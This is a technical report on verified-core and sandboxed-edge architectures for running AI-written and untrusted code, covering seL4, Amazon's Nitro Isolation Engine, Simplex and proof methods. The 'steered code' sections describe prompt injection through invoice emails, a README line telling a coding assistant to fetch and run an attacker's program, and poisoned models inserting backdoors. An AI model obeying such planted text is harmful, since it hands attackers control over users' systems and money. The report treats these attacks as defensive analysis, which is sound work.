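# Verified cores and sandboxed edges: security architectures for AI-written and low-trust code

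## The split between a verified core and a sandboxed edge

Some computer systems that must securely run software nobody fully trusts are split into two parts. A small core controls memory, cryptographic keys and permissions, and its developers prove mathematically that it meets a precise specification. The edge consists of applications, device drivers, libraries and, increasingly, programs that a language model wrote and no person has read closely. Each piece of edge software runs in a sandbox, which limits what it can read, write, call or contact. The designers assume that the edge is full of bugs or that parts of it are malicious, and they build the core so that its rules hold anyway.

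Systems are split this way because software is large and proofs take a lot of work. Mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies an old rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of faults. Nobody has a full proof for a program that large. But the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, can be about a thousand times smaller if most services move out of it. A proof is feasible at that size, and the seL4 microkernel, Heiser's subject, has one.

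### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applied this design to AI-written code in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (18 May 2026). Most of the article is about formal verification, the practice of writing computer-checkable proofs about programs, and the AI systems that now help write these proofs. Near the end, Buterin predicts that software will keep dividing into an insecure edge and a secure core. He expects edge components to run in sandboxes with only the permissions their tasks need, while the core manages everything. The core can still protect the user if an edge component fails, but the user loses their data and money if the core fails.

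Buterin therefore proposes opposite policies for the core and the edge. He expects that AI, by default, will produce a great deal of sloppy code and increase the number of bugs. He accepts this at the edge, because software with minor bugs is often better than no software, but he would accept none of it in the core. He wants developers to keep the core small, shrink it further where they can, and use what they gain from AI to make it more secure. He would treat as cores the operating-system kernel "or part of it", Ethereum itself, the hardware (at least for computing that does not need top performance) and systems connected with the Internet of Things. He does not say which part of the kernel he means, and working that out would take considerable effort.

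Buterin lists sandboxing, permission control, the separation of security-critical code from the rest, type systems and better testing among the techniques that have been reducing vulnerabilities for decades. His new argument is that AI makes proofs practical on a scale that was not feasible before, and that defenders will therefore end up better off, even against attackers who use AI to find flaws.

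### Specification and proof

A proof about a program needs something to prove. That is the specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Suppose a core contains a small function that decides how many bytes of memory a sandboxed program gets. The program requests an amount, and the core grants it up to a limit:

```
def grant(requested, limit):
    if requested <= limit: return requested
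    return limit
```

A specification for this function could read: for all integers *requested* and *limit*, the result *r* satisfies

- *r* ≤ *limit*,
- *r* ≤ *requested*, and
- *r* = *requested* or *r* = *limit*.

The proof goes by cases. If *requested* ≤ *limit*, the function returns *requested*, which is within the limit. If *requested* > *limit*, the function returns *limit*, which is smaller than *requested*. Either way, the result is one of the two permitted values and is no larger than either of them. Every pair of integers falls under one of these cases, so the statement holds for all of them, whereas a test suite with a thousand examples would cover only a thousand pairs. Proofs about real programs have thousands of cases, and people write them in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean that checks each step mechanically. A proof that a program behaves only as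 its specification allows establishes the program's functional correctness.

The proof guarantees only what the three conditions state. Without the last two, a function that ignores the request and always returns *limit* would also pass, so a program that asked for 5 bytes would get the maximum. Even with all three, if *requested* is −5, the function returns −5 and every condition holds. In a language such as C, code that later treats the same 32 bits as an unsigned number would get 4,294,967,291, or about four gigabytes. The proof is correct, but the conditions don't require a grant to be non-negative.

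Heiser points out that people's expectations of a specification are informal, so nobody can prove that it meets all of them. Buterin says much the same about human intentions, and therefore takes a modest view of verification. In his view, types, tests and formal specifications restate an intention in different forms, and a machine checks that they agree. The more independent these statements are, the stronger the evidence that the code does what people intended when they agree.

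For a function as short as `grant`, the specification is no simpler than the code, so a reader gains little by checking one instead of the other. Buterin argues that the gain comes when the goal is much simpler than the implementation. His example is the STARK, a cryptographic proof that somebody ran a computation correctly. The software is intricate, but the property that matters fits in a sentence: if the check succeeds for program *P*, input *x* and output *y*, then *P*(*x*) = *y*, unless somebody has broken the underlying hash function. Some security rules are also much simpler than the code that enforces them. The rule "No sandboxed program reads memory it has no permission to read" is short, though a precise version takes more words, and the code that enforces it may run to thousands of lines.

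### Reference monitors and least privilege

The requirements for a core date back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a person or a running program to reach an object that holds information. He required that the system invoke the monitor on every access, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

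Each of these three requirements prevents a different failure. If a network card can write to memory unchecked, whoever controls the card controls the memory, however good the other checks are. If a program can overwrite the checking code, it can grant itself any permission. If the mechanism is too big to analyse, nobody knows whether it meets the other two requirements. A machine-checked proof is the most thorough analysis now available, which is why Buterin demands a core that is both small and proved.

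Present-day AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools in a loop to reach a goal, often fall short of Anderson's list. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used agents. They compare the language model to a user on an ordinary operating system, an untrusted actor whose every action needs a check, and the agent's runtime software to the kernel. In all four agents, the code that controls access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who took over the input-handling code could interfere with the access check. The agents also usually include security guidance in text files addressed to the model. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies this guidance and that later text can override it. The guidance is not a reference monitor in Anderson's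 terms, because nothing forces an access to pass through it.

The governing rule for the edge is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only the rights the job needs. The rule comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which also recommends fail-safe defaults, meaning that a program has no access until somebody grants it, and economy of mechanism, meaning that protection should be simple and small.

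Conventional desktop systems routinely violate least privilege. A program usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so a calculator can read that person's tax returns. Security researchers use the term ambient authority for rights that a program has because of who runs it, whether or not its task needs them. One alternative is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an unforgeable ticket. A program that holds a ticket for one file can use that file, but the ticket doesn't give it access to any other. Capabilities don't make the program more correct, but they limit the damage it can do when it fails.

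### An invoice tool

A small company, for example, might pay its suppliers using an invoice tool whose code was written by a language model. The tool reads the company's incoming mail, uses a language model to extract the supplier, account number and amount from each invoice, and prepares a payment order. The company's bank pays only orders digitally signed with the company's key, which is stored in the core of the machine that runs the tool. The tool belongs to the edge and runs in a sandbox without access to the key. All it can do with a finished order is pass it to the core, which checks the order against the company's payment rules and signs or rejects it.

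### Trusted and trustworthy

In security writing, a component is "trusted" if its failure can harm the people who depend on it, while "trustworthy" means that they have good reason to rely on it. Lampson adds in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* that a system must be trusted for a particular purpose, such as controlling a shuttle launch or retrieving court opinions.

The invoice tool shows why that addition matters. The company does not trust the tool with its key but still trusts it to copy account numbers and amounts correctly, because a wrong amount that breaks none of the payment rules will get a valid signature. Buterin writes that the core can still protect the user after an edge component has failed, but this protection extends only as far as the core's rules.

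A component can be trusted without being trustworthy. Everything on a machine depends on its operating system's kernel, for example, yet the kernel of a mainstream operating system certainly has bugs. Making a kernel small doesn't by itself make it trustworthy. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial operating systems built on microkernels. A component can also be trustworthy without being trusted, such as a proved-correct calculator that runs in a sealed sandbox and does nothing important. The architecture aims to make the trusted part small and then make it trustworthy.

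The trusted part is usually called the "trusted computing base", but writers disagree about whether it includes verified code. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines it as the components whose compromise undermines the security of the system. By that definition, a kernel belongs to the base whether or not it has been verified. Heiser writes that verification takes the seL4 kernel out of the trusted computing base, because nobody has to trust what has been proved. People still have to trust mathematics, the proof's assumptions and the hardware.

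Heiser's usage coherently covers what people must take on faith, but it makes it easy to forget that a proved kernel can still do as much damage as an unproved one if the hardware misbehaves or an assumption is false. From here on, this report therefore uses the term in the wider sense, to mean the core and the hardware, compilers and tools it depends on. This includes a proved core, because a proof makes the core more trustworthy but doesn't change how much the system relies on it.

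In the wider sense, an AI system's trusted computing base can include the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the language model's weights and its system prompt (the standing instructions from its operator), although they also call the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything runs it. Both descriptions fit an agent with broad rights, because the system's security depends on the model even though the model is unreliable. Moving the signing key into a core would prevent an attacker from using corrupted weights in the invoice tool to extract it, though those weights could still produce bad payment orders. The weights would then no longer be part of the trusted computing base for protecting the key.

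### Careless code, hostile code and steered code

"Low-trust code" covers three different problems, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

Careless code contains mistakes. The invoice tool might read the German-style amount "1.250,00" as one euro and twenty-five cents. Testing, code review, type checks and memory-safe languages reduce the number of such mistakes, and a sandbox keeps a stray write from damaging anything outside it. The frameworks an application is built on can be careless too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. An attacker who finds such a flaw in the tool's attachment reader can make the program hostile by sending a crafted file that runs his own code inside the sandbox.

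Hostile code is written to cause harm. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party "skills", which are add-ons that users install to extend their agents, in February 2026. Ordinary testing is weak protection because an attacker can make the code behave well until the tests are over. The defender has to keep all secrets out of the sandbox and assume that the program will try every way out of it and send the core every malformed request it can construct.

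Steered code works as its developers intended, but an attacker controls the outcome through the data. A fraudster sends the company a convincing invoice in a real supplier's name with a changed account number, and the tool prepares the payment. Because a language model reads the mail, the fraudster can also try putting instructions to the model in the message, an attack known as prompt injection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives.

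A stronger sandbox does not help against this, because the payment order leaves through the channel the tool is supposed to use, with rights the tool is supposed to have. Narrowing those rights does help, for instance by having the core reject any account number that a person has not approved. Keeping outside text separate from instructions also helps, but all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied feed trusted and untrusted data into the same model context.

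AI-written code can be any of the three. It is careless when the model makes ordinary programming errors, which is the case Buterin mainly has in mind. It can be hostile because someone asked a model for malware, but also when the person who asked for the code meant no harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a scenario in which a user asks a coding assistant to set up a popular software project, and the project's README file contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program from an attacker's site. An assistant that obeys such a line could just as easily write a backdoor into the code it delivers, and a poisoned model or a tampered software package could have the same result. If the finished program contains a language model that reads mail or web pages, as the invoice tool does, an attacker can steer the program even if all its code is sound.

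The company that installs the tool usually cannot tell which of these it has. Reading the code carefully might expose a backdoor or a misplaced decimal point, but it would not stop a forged invoice, and a model was used to write the tool largely so that people would not have to do that reading.

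## What belongs in the core

A function belongs in the core only if the system cannot enforce its security rules with that function outside. The fact that nearly every program needs a file system, for example, is not enough reason to put it in the core. If an attacker who took over a function could break a security rule, that function is part of the core, whether or not its designers wanted it there.

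An older test from operating-system design gives almost the same answers. Jochen Liedtke's minimality principle, formulated for microkernels in 1995, keeps out of the kernel anything that programs can do in user mode, the processor's unprivileged mode. *Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?* (Heiser, 2025) accordingly defines a microkernel as the operating-system code that has to run in privileged mode. The rest of the operating system runs in ordinary processes, called servers, which the kernel can restrict like any other program.

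The two tests give different results for the component that holds the invoice company's signing key. It can run in user mode, so under the minimality principle it stays out of the kernel. But an attacker who took it over could sign any payment, so it belongs in the core. A core is therefore usually a kernel plus a few user-mode programs.

In 1981, John Rushby proposed the separation kernel, which is narrower than a microkernel. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes it as a minimal component that only divides a system into isolated compartments. The kernel provides the mechanism, and other software sets the policy by deciding what to isolate, how to share resources and what to run next. Whether that software counts as edge depends on whether the kernel can reject a bad decision, and the two best-known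 verified systems differ on this.

### seL4

The seL4 kernel, which Heiser calls "the assembly language of OSes", provides only a few mechanisms. It lets programs call services in other processes and signal each other. It manages address spaces, which are a thin layer over page tables, the tables that the hardware uses to translate a program's addresses into physical memory addresses. It also runs threads, limits each thread's processor time, and handles hardware exceptions and interrupts. All this takes 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. The kernel has no file system, no networking and almost no support for devices.

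The most unusual omission is memory management. An ordinary kernel keeps a pool of memory, called a heap, for its own records, and draws on it whenever a program starts a thread or opens a file. A program that makes enough requests can exhaust the heap, leaving none for other programs. seL4 has no heap. It reserves memory for its fixed data and a strictly bounded stack, and gives the rest to the first user process as capabilities.

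From then on, a process that needs the kernel to create an object has to supply the memory for it. To start a thread, the kernel needs a record of the thread's state, so the process gives up a piece of its free memory, which the kernel converts into that record. Page tables and communication channels work the same way. If the owner later revokes the capability to the object, its memory becomes free again.

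If the invoice tool holds 64 megabytes and starts threads in an endless loop, it uses up only its own 64 megabytes. Heiser concludes that no process can deny memory to another part of the system by making the kernel consume it. The design also leaves the kernel with no allocator to attack or verify.

But the first user process still has to allocate memory to each subsystem and set which subsystems can communicate. The kernel applies these settings without checking whether they are sound. An attacker who controlled this process could open a channel between any two compartments, so by the membership test it belongs to the core, even though it runs outside the kernel.

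A small payment terminal that Heiser's group built on seL4 illustrates how much such user-mode code there can be. It runs on LionsOS, the group's operating system for embedded devices, in which the designer fixes the modules and their permitted connections in advance. Heiser's 2025 talk lists 15 modules and libraries outside the kernel as trusted, averaging 210 lines each, or a little over 3,000 lines in all. They include the device drivers and the "virtualisers" that separate programs sharing a device. The untrusted libraries, including the network stack and the remote file client, total about 66,000 lines.

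### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon rents out virtual machines, many of which share a computer with other customers' machines. Since 2017, a program called the Nitro Hypervisor has isolated these machines from each other. According to Amazon Science, it also handled business logic, device drivers and features specific to Amazon's cloud, and it wasn't designed with verification in mind.

Instead of trying to prove all of that correct, Amazon moved the isolation code into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and took away the old hypervisor's privileges. The engine sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the stage-two translation tables (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). These tables determine which parts of the computer's physical memory a virtual machine can reach, whatever the operating system inside it puts in its own page tables.

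The hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources to them, schedules them and moves them between computers, but it can no longer access customers' data directly. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine mediates all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices through a minimal set of calls. The engine checks each call, then carries it out or returns an error.

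In Amazon Science's example of a refused request, a guest's virtual processor sends the engine a request to be turned on. A processor has to be running to send a request, so the engine returns the "already on" error code and changes nothing else. The engine also wipes guest memory before anyone can reuse it, so the hypervisor cannot leak one customer's data by giving the same memory to the next.

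This puts the hypervisor in quite a different position from seL4's first process. An attacker who took over the Nitro Hypervisor could ask for one customer's memory on behalf of another, but the engine should refuse. The hypervisor is therefore outside the core for confidentiality and integrity, which require that nobody reads or changes a customer's data without authorisation. It is still inside the core for availability, because it can stop running a customer's machine. Saidi's list of proved properties includes confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

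A core can also contain code that nobody has verified yet. When Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the engine at a 2026 conference, the proofs covered functions including the main calls for managing virtual machines. They did not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices such as network cards. An error in either of these parts could presumably still break isolation.

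### How many Linux flaws a microkernel would have stopped

In *The Jury Is In* (2018), Biggs, Lee and Heiser tried to measure how much it helps to move services out of the kernel. The Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code at the time, and every program on a Linux machine depended on all of them.

Three researchers took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical (a severity score of at least 9 out of 10) in the public CVE list as of late 2017. For each one, they asked what an attacker could have achieved on a hypothetical operating system built on seL4 with all the functions of Linux. They assumed the target was a bug-free application that performs a security-critical task and needs the network, stored files and the display. Two of the researchers judged each flaw separately, and the third decided where they disagreed. Three flaws had too little documentation to classify, which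 left 112.

| What the microkernel design would have changed | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application unaffected, even if the kernel is unverified | 33 | 29% |
| Application unaffected, provided the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only deny the application a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still violate confidentiality or integrity | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

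A bug in a driver for wireless USB devices is one of the 33. A subtraction could give a negative number, which the code treated as a huge positive one when it copied data from the network. In Linux, the driver is part of the kernel, so an attacker could crash the machine or possibly run their own code with full privileges. If the driver ran in a separate process, the same bug would give the attacker only the driver's few rights.

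Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure is correct under their definitions, but it includes the 43 cases in which the attacker can still violate the application's confidentiality or integrity through a service it uses. The 40% of flaws that would not have affected the application at all are a better measure of what the design achieves. Preventing 33 of those 45 flaws requires no proof, so in this sample moving code out of the kernel did more than verifying the code that remained.

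All of these numbers depend on judgements about a system that nobody had built. The study could not count the new bugs a real system would have, including bugs in the messages between its servers. It also assumes an application that relies on other services as little as possible, which it acknowledges is a best case. This assumption affects the assessment of one file-system flaw. The text says that an attacker could only deny service, because a careful application would have encrypted its files, but the table of results also lists the flaw as a threat to confidentiality and integrity.

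One flaw hardly changes the totals. But the paper doesn't report how often the two judges disagreed, and Heiser's group develops seL4. The paper puts the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which doesn't cover mistakes of judgement. I think the study is decent evidence that structure matters a lot, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

### Four jobs for a core

Both seL4 and the Nitro engine mainly isolate compartments. A core can also approve or deny requests, accept code or results only if they come with a valid proof, and take over when the edge misbehaves. These jobs need different kinds of code, so a system that does all four needs a larger core than one that only isolates.

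The core can enforce isolation without information about what the data means, but it needs that information to decide on requests. The invoice company's core has to identify account numbers and check which ones a person has approved, so it must contain some of the company's policy. Heiser's 2025 talk sketches a general-purpose operating system in which one security server makes such decisions. The servers that hold the protected objects check with it before sensitive operations, unless they have a stored answer, and enforce the result. Those servers also belong in the core, since one that failed to check could allow unauthorized access to its objects.

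The core only has to check the code or results that the edge delivers, not how the edge produced them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose developers have verified a slow program, BubbleSort, but cannot verify a fast and complicated one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When the program finishes, the component checks that the items are in order.

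Both restrictions are necessary. Without the ban on changes, the fast program could return a sorted list of the wrong items. Checking the order of *n* items takes *n* − 1 comparisons of neighbours, while BubbleSort can need *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For a million items, that is about a million comparisons instead of 500 billion. If the fast program returns a wrong answer or misses a deadline, BubbleSort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, even if the fast program is hostile.

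### Simplex

Checking the answer works for sorting because a correct answer is easy to recognise. It may be impossible to tell whether a command to an aircraft's control surfaces was the right one. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which he described in 2001, instead checks where the command would take the system.

Simplex pairs a complex controller that performs well but may contain errors with a simple controller that its developers can show is reliable. The complex controller normally runs the system, but a monitor predicts the state each command would produce before the system carries it out. If that state might be unstable, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise the system carries out the command, which Sha describes as giving the complex controller the benefit of the doubt.

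Let *S* be a set of safe states within which the simple controller can always keep the system. Let *f*(*x*, *u*) be the state that results from carrying out command *u* in state *x*. The monitor accepts *u* only if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *S*. A system that starts in *S* therefore stays there, because each command either passes this check or comes from the simple controller.

Suppose a cart is driving towards a wall at 4 metres per second. Its simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared, so the cart needs 4 metres to stop. The complex controller outputs a command to hold the speed for another half-second, in which the cart would cover 2 metres. If the wall is 7 metres away, the cart will have 5 metres left, so the monitor accepts the command. If the wall is 5 metres away, only 3 metres would be left, so the monitor rejects the command and the cart brakes at once, stopping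 1 metre from the wall.

Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. A second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the second one can handle. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes Simplex more generally as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites a related Canadian nuclear rule that a plant's safety systems must be completely separate from its control systems.

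Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller and that the simple controller runs on time. Its ability to take over therefore depends on isolation from the complex software and a guaranteed share of the processor. The core also has to contain the monitor and its model of how the system behaves, because a cart that brakes worse than the model predicts will hit the wall.

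The method also needs a safe action to fall back on. The invoice company's core can hold a suspicious order until a person has looked at it, but there is no such action after a program has leaked a signing key. A hostile controller can also still do anything within *S*, such as driving the cart to the wrong place at a safe speed.

### Hard cases

Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and page tables do not limit this direct memory access. The driver tells the device where to write, so a hostile driver could have a network card overwrite the kernel. On a machine with no other protection, the driver for such a device is therefore part of the core, however few permissions it officially has.

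A driver can move out of the core if the machine has an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the code that configures the IOMMU has to stay in the core. With this protection, LionsOS can run unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* reports that NOVA, another small kernel that runs virtual machines, now has this protection for AMD processors and enables it by default.

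Even so, a driver can reach more than memory. One of the five flaws that a microkernel would not have helped with was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to an internal bus. The phone did not require its firmware or bootloader to be signed, so an attacker could use the bus to replace either one and control the phone before the kernel started. To get this driver out of the core, the designers would have to make the phone reject unsigned firmware or put a small trusted filter on the bus.

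Whether a scheduler belongs in the core depends on the rule the core must enforce. If the rule is only that no compartment may read or change another's memory, a hostile scheduler can't break it by choosing which compartment runs next. Amazon leaves that choice to the hypervisor. But switching between virtual machines involves saving one machine's registers and loading another's, and the engine has to control access to those registers.

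If the rule is that a safety-critical task must run on time, the core has to enforce limits on processor time. Heiser describes a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing in every 100 and that a network driver must be able to interrupt. seL4 can restrict the driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, so it never takes more than a fifth of the processor's time. Software outside seL4 can set these limits, but it could then starve the control loop, so it belongs in the core too. Heiser expects the proofs for the version of seL4 with these time limits in 2027.

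Password prompts are harder, because one end of the channel is a person. Even perfect isolation doesn't protect the password if an edge program can draw a convincing copy of the prompt and the user types it there. For this reason, Biggs and colleagues counted the display among the resources an attacker must not control, although they thought such attacks would often be difficult.

The invoice company has the same problem when a person approves a new account number. If the edge draws the approval screen, it can show the supplier's real number while sending the fraudster's number to the core. The core therefore has to control both what the person sees and the approval button. On an ordinary computer, this could bring a large graphics driver into the core. Heiser's payment terminal reuses a Linux graphics driver in a virtual machine. This protects the rest of the terminal from the driver but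 doesn't make what the screen shows trustworthy. A separate device with a tiny display and one button would need much less trusted code.

A blockchain's computers use its consensus rules to decide whether to accept a block of transactions. Buterin is right to count Ethereum itself as a core, even though the software that applies these rules runs as an ordinary application on each computer's operating system, because nothing else enforces a rule such as "nobody spends money without the owner's signature." The software that proposes blocks can mostly stay outside the core, since the other computers check each block before they accept it.

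Unlike most cores, consensus code also needs a specification that fixes the one correct answer for every possible input, however unusual. A memory allocator can refuse a strange request and still be safe. But if half of a blockchain's computers refuse a strange transaction and the other half accept it, they no longer agree on who owns what, even if each half followed a reasonable reading of the rules.

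## What a proof about the core establishes

Developers use "verified" to mean very different things. One team may have proved only that its program never writes outside its own memory, while another has proved that no virtual machine can get any information about its neighbours. The properties researchers have proved about seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine build on each other, so it is easiest to start with the weakest.

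### Memory safety and runtime errors

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory that it has reserved for the purpose and not yet given back. Suppose the core on the invoice company's machine reserves 34 bytes for an account number and then copies in whatever the tool sends. An attacker who has taken over the tool can send 200 bytes. The last 166 overwrite whatever follows in memory, which may include the address of the code that the core will run next. In that case, the attacker can run his own code with the core's rights and read the signing key.

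Memory safety rules out this attack and related ones, such as tricking a program into using memory it has already freed. Amazon wrote the Nitro engine in Rust, whose compiler rejects most programs with such faults. Saidi describes the compiler's checks as a first layer of assurance.

A memory-safe program can still crash. In Rust, for example, the `unwrap` operation takes the value out of a variable, but aborts the program if the variable holds the marker `None` instead. A crash is a nuisance in a photo app, but the Nitro engine runs beneath every virtual machine on a computer, so a customer who found a request that made it abort could take down other customers' machines too. An endless loop could do similar damage, so Amazon's proofs also show that each verified operation finishes.

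### Contracts

A core that signs every order without checking it can still be memory-safe, never abort and always finish. To rule out logic errors like this one, its developers have to prove functional correctness. They start by writing a contract for each function. A contract consists of a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees when it returns.

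The `grant` function compared a single request with a limit. A more useful core would keep a running total of the memory each program holds:

```
def charge(used, requested, limit):
    total = used + requested
    if total <= limit: return total
    return used
```

This function returns the new total, or the old one if the request would exceed the limit. Let all the numbers be 32-bit integers between 0 and 4,294,967,295. The precondition is *used* ≤ *limit*, and the postcondition is that the result is at most *limit*. (A full contract would also state when the core has to accept a request.)

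The proof works backwards from the postcondition and asks, at each point, what has to be true for the rest of the function to succeed:

- Before the `if`, either *total* ≤ *limit* or *used* ≤ *limit* must hold, because the function returns *used* when *total* is too large.
- Before the addition, the same condition must hold with *used* + *requested* in place of *total*. The sum must also be at most 4,294,967,295, or it won't fit in 32 bits.

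The condition at the top is the function's weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees the postcondition. The function meets its contract if the contract's precondition implies the weakest precondition. Here it doesn't, because *used* ≤ *limit* does not guarantee that the sum fits.

The failed proof reveals an attack. If a program holds 1,000 bytes and requests 4,294,967,000 more, the sum is too big for 32 bits, and a C program would drop the excess and keep 704. The function would accept the request, and the core would hand over almost four gigabytes while recording 704 bytes. Rearranging the comparison fixes this:

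```
def charge(used, requested, limit):
    if requested <= limit - used: return used + requested
    return used
```

The subtraction cannot go below zero because *used* ≤ *limit*. The addition now happens only if the sum is within the limit, so the sum always fits and the proof succeeds.

Amazon Science also explains the method with the example of an addition that must not overflow. The Nitro team applies the method in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using custom automation. It writes its contracts in separation logic, which was designed for programs that manipulate memory directly. In this logic, a contract mentions only the memory a function uses, and the rest of memory stays unchanged. Developers can then rely on the contract without rereading the function's code or listing the thousands of things a call doesn't change.

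A proof of functional correctness also rules out hidden behaviour. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the seL4 team's account of the proof it completed in 2009, the kernel implements the behaviour in its specification "and nothing more". If a malicious developer or a poisoned model added a secret call that gave anyone with the right password access to all memory, the proof would fail unless the specification also included that call.

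### Refinement

A contract describes one function, but people who want to know whether a kernel isolates programs need a specification of the whole kernel. The code refines this specification if every behaviour of the code is a behaviour that the specification allows. If *B*(*X*) is the set of all possible behaviours of *X*, this means

*B*(code) ⊆ *B*(specification).

To prove this, the developers first define when a state of the code matches a state of the specification. For example, the code might store free memory as a linked list of addresses, while the specification describes it as a set. They then show that whenever the two states match and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which the states match again. So if the states match at the start, they match throughout every run.

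Refinement works in only one direction, because the specification can allow behaviours that the code never shows. For example, it might allow the core to hand out any free block of memory, while the code always picks the lowest-numbered one. Leaving that choice open keeps the specification short and lets programmers choose a fast method.

Refinement lets people study the short specification instead of the long code. If no behaviour of the specification gives one block of memory to two programs, then no behaviour of the code does, because every behaviour of the code is also a behaviour of the specification. The seL4 proofs use an intermediate design between the specification and the C code. The Nitro proofs connect the contracts to a higher-level description in which each hypercall is a single step.

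### Integrity and confidentiality

Code can correctly implement a bad specification, so the developers also prove security properties of the specification itself and use refinement to show that those properties hold for the code.

Integrity is the rule against unauthorised changes. For the Nitro engine, Mulligan states it as the property that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of any other. On the invoice company's machine, integrity would stop a hijacked tool from adding the fraudster's account to the list of approved accounts, unless the company had given the tool write access to that list.

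An observer who could see the whole machine would recognise a breach of integrity in a single run. Confidentiality is harder to define, because a program can reveal a secret without copying it. A program leaks a secret if its visible behaviour would change if the secret were different, so the definition has to compare two runs.

Noninterference makes this comparison precise. Write *s* ≈ *t* if an observer cannot tell the states *s* and *t* apart. For a system in which each state has exactly one next state, the property is:

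if *s* ≈ *t*, and one step takes *s* to *s*′ and *t* to *t*′, then *s*′ ≈ *t*′.

If this holds for every step, it holds for any number of steps, so two runs that start out looking the same will always look the same, even if their secrets differ.

Amazon Science illustrates a violation with two machines, A and B, that each have a public and a private register. The observer sees only the public one. Suppose both public registers contain 0, while the private register contains 0 in A and 1 in B. The observer cannot tell the machines apart. Both then run this program:

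```
if private == 1: public = 1
```

Machine A still shows 0, but machine B now shows 1, so the observer can tell what each private register contains. No instruction copied the private register into the public one, so a check for copying alone would have missed the leak, but the program fails the noninterference test.

Kernels can leak information through error codes. If programs shared a pool of kernel memory, one program could fill the pool to send a 1 and empty it to send a 0, and another could read the bit by trying to create a thread and checking whether the kernel refused. seL4 has no such pool, so it does not have this channel.

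Real systems have to let some information through. The confidentiality theorem that Becker, Chong and colleagues presented for the Nitro engine in 2026 allows "permitted declassification flows", in which a guest may reveal certain things. The seL4 theorem permits indirect flows. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the proof originated, calls this property *intransitive* noninterference and gives an example with compartments for the internet, a malware filter and office work. Data may pass from the internet to the filter and from the filter to the office, but not directly from the internet to the office. The seL4 theorem does not cover timing leaks.

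### How a correct implementation can leak

Refinement always preserves integrity but does not always preserve confidentiality. Integrity restricts each run separately, so if every run the specification allows is harmless, every run of the code is too.

Suppose the specification lets the company's core give each signed order any unused reference number. The specification allows the same numbers whatever the key is, but a malicious programmer could make the code choose an even number when the next bit of the key is 0 and an odd number when it is 1. The code would still refine the specification, because every number it chose would be allowed. After 256 orders, though, a tool that kept the reference numbers would have a complete 256-bit key.

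The specification kept the key confidential only because every visible result was possible with every key. The code ruled out some results, and which ones depended on the key, so a visible result could reveal information about the key. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox.

To prove confidentiality, the seL4 team removed from the specification the open choices whose outcome a program could observe. For example, the original specification let the scheduler pick any thread that was ready to run, so the team specified exactly how the kernel chooses. Once the specification allows only one visible result in each situation, the C code cannot leak a secret through its choice, and confidentiality carries over from the specification to the code. Amazon Science says that refinement also connects the layers of the Nitro proof, but doesn't explain how the Nitro team handles open choices.

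### From C to machine code

Processors run machine code, which a compiler produces from the C code. Heiser points out that GCC, the compiler the seL4 team uses, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably has bugs. C is also ambiguous in places, so the compiler could give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proof.

The seL4 team's answer is translation validation, which checks the compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, describes a tool that converts both the C code and the machine code into a common intermediate language representing the order in which instructions run. Programs called SMT solvers, which settle logical questions about numbers automatically, then prove the two versions equivalent, one short stretch of code at a time. The number of possible states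 grows exponentially with the processor's word length, so moving from 32-bit to 64-bit processors was difficult.

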